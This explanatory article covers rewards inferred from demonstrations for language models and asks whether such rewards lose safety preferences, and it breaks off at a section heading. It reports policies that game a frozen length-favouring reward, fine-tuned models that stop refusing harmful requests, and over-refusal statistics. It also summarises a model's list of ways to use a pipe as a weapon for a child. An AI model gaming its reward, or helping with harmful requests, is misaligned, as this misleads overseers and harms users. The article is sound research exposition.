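# Why rewards inferred from helpfulness demonstrations can lose safety preferences

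## What is a reward inferred from demonstrations, and what would it mean for it to lose safety?

Developers train large language models partly by scoring their answers. The score, called the reward, usually comes from a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers use that number to pick the best of several answers, or to train a model to give answers that score well. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers and marks the better one. Researchers have also tried using only a set of good example answers, and working out a reward under which those examples would score well. The general name for this is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring the reward that observed behaviour appears to be aimed at.

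A reward inferred from demonstrations depends on what the demonstrations show. If almost all of them are helpful replies to harmless questions, the reward may rank helpful answers well and still rank a dangerous answer above a refusal.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives an example conversation in which a child asks a chatbot how to use a pipe as a weapon, and later how to use an animal as one. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, objects that using animals this way is unethical, but then gives a numbered list of ways to use the pipe, as a baton, spear or club. After further training, the same model declines to help and suggests alternatives, such as talking to a trusted adult, exercising to work off steam or learning self-defence safely.

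Now imagine a reward that someone has inferred only from helpful replies to ordinary questions, about mending a bicycle, say, or wording an email. Which of the two answers would score higher? The list of weapons has a lot in common with those replies, being organised, specific and on topic. The refusal has some of the same qualities, since it is polite and full of concrete suggestions, but it opens by declining, and no reply in the collection does that. Nothing in the examples settles the matter. (Wiliński and colleagues did not build a reward like this one. They drew their examples evenly from helpfulness and harmlessness sources.)

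### Demonstrations, preference pairs and reward models

A demonstration is a prompt with one example answer for the model to imitate. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply that apologises, explains and names a new deadline. A preference pair adds a second, worse answer to the same prompt: "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

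Developers ordinarily use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. This treats a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answers more probable by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y|x)$ over the dataset. The model becomes better at imitating the demonstrations, but developers don't get an explicit objective that they can inspect or optimise, which is what Wiliński and colleagues want to provide.

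Preference pairs lead to a reward model by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Suppose each answer has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge picks answer $i$ over answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number. The probability that the judge picks the chosen answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$ is then

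$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. To train the reward model, developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset. The loss is about 2.13 for a pair misranked by two points and 0.13 for a pair ranked correctly by the same margin, so training mostly corrects mistakes.

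Only the difference between scores matters. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 3 for a refusal is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

A demonstration supplies only one of the two answers in that formula. To infer a reward without preference pairs, researchers generally compare the demonstrations with contrast samples, often answers that the policy itself writes to the same prompts. The result is a demonstration-derived reward, which does the same job as any other reward model and differs only in the source of its information.

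### How a reward changes a model

The simplest use of a reward leaves the model alone. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The other main use is reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples answers from the policy and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pushed too far, this finds answers that exploit flaws in the reward, so developers add a charge for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is

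$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

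The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer weighted up or down by its reward. How much a faulty reward damages safety depends on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the reference policy refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and a faulty reward scores the compliant answer one point above the refusal. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy complies about 23% of the time. If the developer optimises harder, with $\beta = 0.25$, the same reward leads it to comply about 86% of the time.

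### Why infer a reward from demonstrations at all?

Researchers infer rewards from demonstrations mostly because preference labels have problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) lists noise, ambiguity, high labelling costs and the privacy risk of showing data to annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a check for label errors in two public datasets. An automatic tool flagged 6.09% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, which a language model had labelled, and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which humans and models had labelled together. These figures are only rough estimates of the noise, because a flagged label is suspicious but not proven wrong.

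Replacing human annotators with a language model cuts the cost, but their labels often differ. In an experiment from *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a model relabelled pairs that people had already judged. Its labels matched the human ones 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The cost argument is weaker if people have to write new demonstrations, though. Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations are typically more expensive to obtain than preference pairs, and Sun and van der Schaar agree that asking users to write ideal answers at scale would be prohibitively expensive. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. The argument works best where a developer has already collected demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, or where a strong model can write them. Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1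 write theirs. In their main experiment, supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations produced a model that beat the original in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Further training against a reward inferred from the same demonstrations raised this to 85.8%, so the demonstrations contained information that supervised fine-tuning had not used.

A more theoretical hope comes from Zeng and colleagues, who argue that a policy which merely imitates tends to go wrong in situations its examples never covered, whereas a reward captures what the expert was after and can guide behaviour in new situations too. For a dataset with no harmful requests, a harmful request is one of those new situations. If the argument is right in general, the reward should also guide behaviour on harmful requests, but whether it does is an open question.

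### Helpfulness, harmlessness and refusal

The split between helpfulness and harmlessness goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes assistants trained for both at the AI company Anthropic. Helpfulness is, roughly, how well an answer serves what the user is trying to do. Harmlessness means avoiding answers that would hurt the user or someone else. According to the follow-up work, *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers labelled the more helpful answer in one collection and the more harmless answer in another, for which they also wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Models trained on both collections were significantly more harmless than those trained on the helpfulness data alone.

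Some refusals only decline the request ("I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that"), while others also offer something useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI builds this difference into training. It counts an answer as directly helpful if it does the task, and as indirectly helpful if it offers relevant alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. OpenAI's reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. To use invented scores, the list of pipe weapons might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A refusal with good alternatives might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, while a curt refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reward inferred from demonstrations has no separate safety factor unless someone adds one, so anything it reflects about safety has to come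 from the demonstrations, or from the model or features it is built on.

A model can also fail by over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about computers. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) cite a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to look out for. They tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of good judgement, though a correlation across models doesn't prove that the two kinds of refusal must go together.

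The most important quantity here is safety discrimination, a reward's ability to score a safe answer above an unsafe one for the same harmful prompt. It is a special case of accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) defines as the share of answer pairs that a reward puts in the right order. A reward that scored every refusal above every other answer would have perfect safety discrimination, so evaluations also need to test rewards on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

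### What exactly can be lost?

"The model became less safe" can describe three different events, which people often confuse. The reward may be higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The trained policy may start to comply with harmful requests. Or the model may no longer detect that a request is harmful.

A reward's ranking of answers does not by itself determine how the trained policy behaves. In the made-up case above, the reward had the wrong ranking, but the policy still mostly refused because the KL penalty held it near its starting point. Conversely, Razin and colleagues proved that a reward with perfect accuracy can train a policy extremely slowly if the answers the policy is likely to give all receive nearly the same score. A reward could therefore always score refusals slightly above compliance and still hardly change what the model does.

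A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while its internal representations still distinguish them from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models that normally refuse harmful requests. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first replied "I can't fulfill that request." After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers that doesn't recommend robbing banks, its reply began "1. Plan the heist". When it was instead given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems, it still refused.

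Across 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than before. Cao and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change showed up later, at the last position before the answer begins, where the internal states for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones. So the information was still there, and the refusals had gone. (A probe shows what a model's states contain. It doesn't show that the model uses it.)

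Cao and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, without a reward, so their result is evidence about behaviour and knowledge but doesn't show how a reward would rank responses. It does suggest a possibility worth checking, which is that a reward model built on a language model might represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without that difference affecting its score.

### The hypothesis

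A newly inferred reward never had a safety preference, so saying that it can "lose" one implies a comparison. The comparison is either with a reward inferred in the same way from examples that show more harm avoidance, or with the people who wrote the examples, who would presumably have refused to help a child make weapons if asked.

The first comparison leads to a testable hypothesis. Let $c$ be the coverage of harm avoidance in a demonstration dataset. In the simplest experiment, this is the share of demonstrations that decline a harmful request or avoid the harm while answering it. A researcher prepares several datasets that differ only in $c$, infers a reward from each by the same method, and computes two numbers for each reward. $S(c)$ is safety discrimination, the share of harmful prompts on which the reward scores the safe answer higher. $H(c)$ is the share of ordinary prompts on which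 it scores the more helpful answer higher. The hypothesis is that as $c$ falls, $S(c)$ falls while $H(c)$ holds steady or rises.

If $S$ stayed high with almost no harm avoidance in the data, the hypothesis would be wrong, and the preference for safety would probably be coming from the underlying language model. If $S$ and $H$ fell together, the reward would be worse overall, which is a different problem. If $S$ fell to 50%, the reward would be no better than chance at identifying the safe answer. Below 50%, it would favour the unsafe answer, and optimising a model for it would push the model towards unsafe answers.

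Some reward models trained on preference pairs also show this pattern. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that UltraRM-13b and zephyr-7b-gemma-v0.1 score poorly on prompts that call for a refusal and highly on harmless prompts that only look dangerous, as one would expect of models that were built to reward helpfulness and give little weight to safety. These results show that a reward can have this pattern, but not that learning from demonstrations produces it.

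A fair test would hold constant the number of demonstrations, their style and author, the underlying language model and the contrast samples, since a change in any of these could also lower $S$. The share $c$ is also a crude measure of coverage, which is the range of prompts and behaviours in a dataset. A thousand refusals to explain bomb-making may do little to improve how the reward scores answers to a question about self-harm, where the safe answer is often not a refusal.

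## How is a reward computed when there are only demonstrations?

If a reward model is trained only to give demonstrations a high score, the easiest solution is to give every answer the same high score, which makes the reward useless for ranking answers. Preference pairs avoid this problem because the rejected answer has to score lower than the chosen one. A method that has only demonstrations needs other answers to score lower, and the main methods differ mostly in which answers they use.

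### Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning

One option is to look for the reward whose best policy would have been most likely to write the demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, set this up as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

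The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The outer problem looks like supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, except that the developer adjusts the reward parameters $\theta$, and the policy changes only because the reward changes.

Solved literally, this would mean retraining a language model after every small change to the reward. The exact solution from the previous section offers a way round that. Its logarithm is

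$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\theta(x), \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward. The second grows when the demonstration scores higher. The third is a penalty that grows when any answer scores higher. Adding a constant to every score raises the second term and the penalty equally, which leaves the total unchanged and rules out the trivial reward.

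Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but a standard identity turns the penalty into something that a developer can estimate from samples:

$$\log Z_\theta(x) = \max_{\pi}\;\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big]/\beta - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

Substituting it gives a contest between the reward and the policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

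Here $y$ is a demonstration and $\tilde y$ is the policy's own answer to the same prompt. The difference of two scores is familiar from the Bradley–Terry model, with the policy's answer now in the place of the rejected one. The gradient is just as simple:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big].$$

The algorithm takes a prompt with its demonstration, samples an answer from the policy, and adjusts the reward so that the demonstration scores slightly higher and the sampled answer slightly lower. After $K$ such steps, it updates the policy to suit the new reward, and it repeats this cycle $T$ times. Li and colleagues set $T = 1$ in their experiments with an explicit reward model to save time. They trained the reward on the whole dataset before training the policy, so all the contrast samples came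 from the initial policy.

Li and colleagues also give a toy example. A prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy considers equally likely, and only the third appears in the demonstrations. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the inferred reward is $R$ for the third answer and 0 for the others. Supervised fine-tuning would push the third answer's probability to 100%. The policy that is optimal for the inferred reward gives it a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is about 79% when $R = 2\beta$. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage because a pre-trained model keeps some of its earlier knowledge. But the two undemonstrated answers would both get a reward of 0 even if one were excellent and the other dangerous.

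There is also an implicit version that needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\log\pi_\theta$ expresses the reward through the policy:

$$\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta} = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z_\theta(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts one answer's score from another's. The algorithm then updates the language model itself, raising the probability of the demonstration relative to the reference policy and lowering that of the model's own answer.

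This is very close to self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which other researchers had derived from a two-player game. SPIN treats each demonstration as the winner of a preference pair and the model's own answer as the loser. Li and colleagues show that SPIN is the special case of their implicit method in which the model generates these answers once, before training, instead of refreshing them during training. Refreshing them made little difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Its average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN, and to 61.03 with the best setting of the implicit method.

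The contrast samples themselves seem to matter more. When Li and colleagues trained small models on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's preference dataset, supervised fine-tuning produced a model that gave the rejected answers in the test set a higher probability than the preferred ones. Both of their own methods got the order right, although neither had trained on a rejected answer. (That result pools helpfulness and harmlessness data, so it doesn't isolate safety.)

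### Classifiers that recognise demonstrations

A discriminator is a classifier that tells demonstrations from the policy's answers. Its output $D(x,y)$ is the estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,\tilde y)\big)\big].$$

If the demonstrator writes an answer with probability $\pi_E(y|x)$, the best possible discriminator outputs $\pi_E/(\pi_E + \pi)$. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use it to define the reward

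$$r(x,y) = \log D(x,y) - \log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)},$$

where the second equality holds for that ideal discriminator. An answer that the demonstrator would write four times as often as the policy has $D = 0.8$ and a reward of about 1.39. An answer that both would write equally often has a reward of 0. This is also easy to compute, because a neural classifier usually gets $D$ by passing a raw score through the function $\sigma$, and the reward is just that raw score.

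A policy that maximises this reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$, whereas supervised fine-tuning minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)$. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for missing anything the demonstrator does, which encourages the model to spread its probability widely. Maximising the reward instead penalises the model for doing things the demonstrator wouldn't do.

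In theory, the discriminator should be retrained as the policy improves. Sun and van der Schaar consider that too unstable and compute-intensive for language models, so they train it once and use it for best-of-N selection. They also avoid the obvious choice of training it on the demonstrations themselves, because these often come from people or a stronger model. The discriminator can recognise their answers by the verbs they favour or their formatting, without learning anything about quality. Used as a reward, it would then favour answers that sound like the demonstrator.

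Their solution is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations first, then use the fine-tuned model's answers as positive examples and the initial model's answers as negative ones. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, so there are fewer irrelevant differences between them. The discriminator learns what fine-tuning changed. Because it isn't trained on the demonstrations directly, it can't learn a demonstrated behaviour that the fine-tuned model failed to pick up.

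In best-of-N tests, this version achieved higher win rates and scores than two alternatives that used raw demonstrations as positives. On the helpfulness task, with GPT-4 as the judge, answers selected by this reward beat those of the fine-tuned model in 93.2% of comparisons and lost in 2.9%. Answers selected by a reward trained on preference pairs did slightly better than this reward's answers, winning 38.3% of comparisons and losing 31.8%, with the rest tied.

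### PARED: a discriminator with eight inputs

Wiliński and colleagues tackle the same problem by restricting what the discriminator can look at. Their method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), does use raw demonstrations as positives and the policy's answers as negatives, but it first reduces every answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which another language model (Gemma 3 27B) assigns on a scale from 1 to 10
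- five numbers for the mix of topics in the answer, which a statistical model derives from its words
- the length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, divided by 2,048.

Call these eight numbers $z$. PARED adds their squares and all products of two different features, for 44 terms in total, and fits a logistic regression:

$$D(z) = \sigma\big(w^{\top}P_2(z) + b\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log D(z).$$

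$P_2(z)$ is the list of 44 terms, $w$ holds their weights and $b$ is a constant. The reward is at most zero and approaches zero as an answer becomes easier to mistake for a demonstration. People can inspect these weights, unlike those of a reward model with billions of parameters.

The feature list determines what the reward can depend on, and the demonstrations set the weights. Two answers with the same eight feature values get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. PARED can respond to safety because someone chose to include a harmlessness score, which is based on Gemma's judgement rather than on the demonstrations. If the demonstrations were no more harmless than the policy's answers, the regression would probably give that score little or no weight.

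In the main experiments, the prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, and GPT-5.1 answered each one twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience has its own discriminator, so a feature can count for more with children than with adults, but both audiences share a single policy.

The first test of the reward used answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as contrast samples. On held-out prompts, a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen GPT-OSS answer 83.3% of the time for adults and 91.0% for children. (This measure is called the AUC, and chance is 50%.) A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the highest-scoring of 16 GPT-OSS answers to each prompt with a random one of the other 15. Excluding ties, the highest-scoring answer won 54.1% of the time for adults, which is not clearly better than chance, and 62.7% for children. The pooled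 win rate was 58.2%.

To explain why such good classifiers helped so little, Wiliński and colleagues point out that telling GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS's is a different task from ranking 16 answers by GPT-OSS, which were also rather alike. One of their control experiments supports the distinction between the tasks. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstration instructions and the other with neutral instructions, the pooled AUC dropped from 87.5% to 67.6%. Some of that drop may reflect a smaller difference in quality, but even with only eight features, the discriminator was probably also detecting which model wrote each answer, as Sun and van der Schaar feared.

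To show how well each method trains a policy, the table gives win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with 4,000 demonstrations, again without ties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Here, each pair consisted of a demonstration and a saved answer from the policy. "Judge scores only" means reinforcement learning on the plain average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator.

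| Training | Starting model | Adult | Child | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| DPO | Original | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Judge scores only | Original | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| PARED | Original | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| DPO | Fine-tuned | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Judge scores only | Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| PARED | Fine-tuned | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

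The rows for judge scores are the most informative comparison because they show what the learned weights add to Gemma's scores. The weights added nothing when training started from the original model. They added a lot when it started from the fine-tuned model, which got worse when trained on the judge scores alone but improved with PARED.

That advantage didn't carry over to a second policy model, Gemma 3 4B. PARED after fine-tuning reached 61.8% against the original model, compared with 50.1% for fine-tuning alone, but training on the judge scores reached 75.9%. PARED also outperformed fine-tuning on a different dataset, UltraFeedback, where DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations. It reached 71.7% starting from the original Qwen model and 66.6% starting from the fine-tuned one, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone. With only 500 demonstrations from Anthropic's prompts, PARED reached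 64.6% or 65.5%, depending on the starting model, compared with 57.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean closer imitation. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the overall distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations grew in all three setups. A single judge model produced all the win rates, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may reflect its bias toward certain styles or lengths.

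PARED normally refits its discriminator throughout training, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent answers and the matching demonstrations. To test whether refitting matters, Wiliński and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned Qwen model against a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze. The frozen discriminator had positive weights on both length and squared length. Other terms also involved length, but the policy could generally increase its reward by writing more. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 7.6%, meaning that the policy's answers nearly always received a higher reward than the demonstrations.

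With refitting, those long answers became contrast samples, so the discriminator could learn that they didn't look like demonstrations. The average length reached only 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near chance. Against the original model, the policy trained with refitting won 85.8% of decided comparisons, while the one trained on the frozen reward won 58.1%. Removing length as a feature worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with refitting.

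Length was fairly easy to catch because tokens are easy to count and the weight on length was visible. The same thing could happen with any feature that separates the demonstrations from the contrast samples. Refitting only helps with flaws that appear in the policy's answers to the training prompts, because the discriminator gets no other new answers.

### Reading the reward off a model's own probabilities

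The remaining methods don't train a reward model. A fine-tuned language model already gives every answer a probability, and *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one above) proves that these probabilities can be used to recover a reward, called the endogenous reward.

The argument works token by token. Let the state $s_h$ be the prompt plus everything written so far, and let the action $a_h$ be the next token. Reinforcement learning uses a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, for the total reward to expect from choosing action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing well from there. In the "soft" variant, the policy also gets a bonus for staying varied, and the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the possible actions:

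$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. One established form of IRL finds the Q-function that maximises the sum of $Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_h)$ over all the tokens in the demonstrations. By the second formula, that difference equals $\alpha\log\pi(a_h|s_h)$. Maximising the sum therefore means making the demonstrated tokens as probable as possible, which supervised fine-tuning already does. The Q-function is in the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

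To get from the Q-function to a reward, subtract the value of the state that follows:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}) = \alpha\log\pi(a_h|s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}).$$

When these rewards are added up over a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything cancels except the value at the start (the value after the last token is zero by definition):

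$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y|x) + V(x).$$

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The reward therefore ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them. It needs no contrast samples, because training already compared each demonstrated token with every other token in the vocabulary.

What happens if a developer trains a model on its own endogenous reward? With the model itself as the reference policy and the usual KL penalty, the exact solution becomes

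$$\pi^{*}(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Likely answers become more likely, and unlikely ones less likely. With $\alpha = \beta$, a model goes from showing a behaviour 90% of the time to showing it about 99% of the time, whether or not the behaviour is good. Li and colleagues warn that a model could amplify its own biases this way.

They also prove two results in the method's favour, both assuming that the expert behind the demonstrations was optimal, in the soft sense, for some true reward. First, if the model's log-probability for any token in any state is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length of the answer. Second, a policy that maximises the endogenous reward has a worst-case shortfall that grows in proportion to $H$, whereas the original model's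 shortfall can grow with $H^2$.

The first guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The difference can never exceed 1, so for a 500-token answer with $\alpha = 1$ the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004. And $\varepsilon$ covers every state, including replies to kinds of request that no demonstration contains.

The reward still did well on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where it picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model in the comparison. But Li and colleagues took the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers had also used preference data, so this result doesn't show how well a reward from demonstrations alone would do. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

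### Scoring how far fine-tuning raised an answer's probability

Ranking by probability has an obvious drawback. A bland answer can be likely just because text like it is common, and a long answer is nearly always less likely than a short one, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Log-ratio rewards compare the fine-tuned model with an earlier version of itself. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use

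$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}(y|x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{PT}}$ is the pre-trained model and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one answer from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$ and leaves another at $10^{-15}$. The second answer is still a thousand times more likely, so the endogenous reward prefers it. The log-ratio gives the first answer about 4.6 and the second 0. An answer whose probability didn't change always gets 0, however good or bad it is.

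A perfect version of Sun and van der Schaar's classifier would output this same ratio, because they train it to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. The implicit reward in maximum-likelihood IRL is also this ratio, apart from the factor $\beta$ and a term that depends only on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues skip the extra training and compute the ratio directly from two models that the developer already has.

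They then continue training the fine-tuned model on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two models can score any answer to any prompt, so PPO, unlike SPIN, can use prompts that have no demonstration. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on one collection of demonstrations and took the prompts for PPO from another. The model's average score over four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, mathematics, science questions and conversation, rose from 29.96 after fine-tuning to 32.43 after PPO. The average was 28.29 with SPIN and 24.22 with longer fine-tuning.

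So the reward carried over to new prompts, at least ordinary ones like these. Zhang and colleagues caution that it may carry over less well if the pre-trained model is small, the demonstrations are poor or the fine-tuning has overfitted.

A developer can give the log-ratio as a reward all at once when the answer ends, or token by token as the model writes. The total is the same, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but training can turn out quite differently. When Zhang and colleagues gave the reward token by token, answers grew longer and longer. Nearly every token received some reward, and the token that ends an answer received nothing extra. Giving the whole sum at the end fixed the problem.

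Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, came to the opposite conclusion about token-by-token rewards. (This is a third team whose first author is called Li.) They start from much the same proof that supervised fine-tuning is a form of IRL, but they compare the fine-tuned model with a checkpoint that they saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_h|s_h) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a_h|s_h).$$

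The reward for a token is then the amount that the second half of fine-tuning added to its log-probability. In one example, a worker earns \$10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. Li and colleagues changed a correct solution to multiply the overtime hours by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed about the same for most other tokens, so it showed where the mistake was, which a single score for the whole answer couldn't have done.

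They tested the method on four pre-trained models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the trained models beat their fine-tuned starting points in 57.3% to 66.7% of comparisons. Giving the same reward only at the end of each answer lowered the win rate for all four models, from 61.0% to 46.6% for Mistral-7B. Their baseline, a half-trained checkpoint, is much closer to the final model than a pre-trained one is. This may explain why they didn't see Zhang and colleagues' runaway answers, but neither paper tests this.

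When Li and colleagues removed the baseline and rewarded plain log-probability, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 60.6% to 49.8%, which they attributed to the bias towards short answers. A checkpoint from around the middle of fine-tuning worked best as the baseline. Earlier checkpoints made the rewards too large and noisy, and later ones were too similar to the final model to leave much difference to reward.

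## Why might such a reward fail to prefer a refusal?

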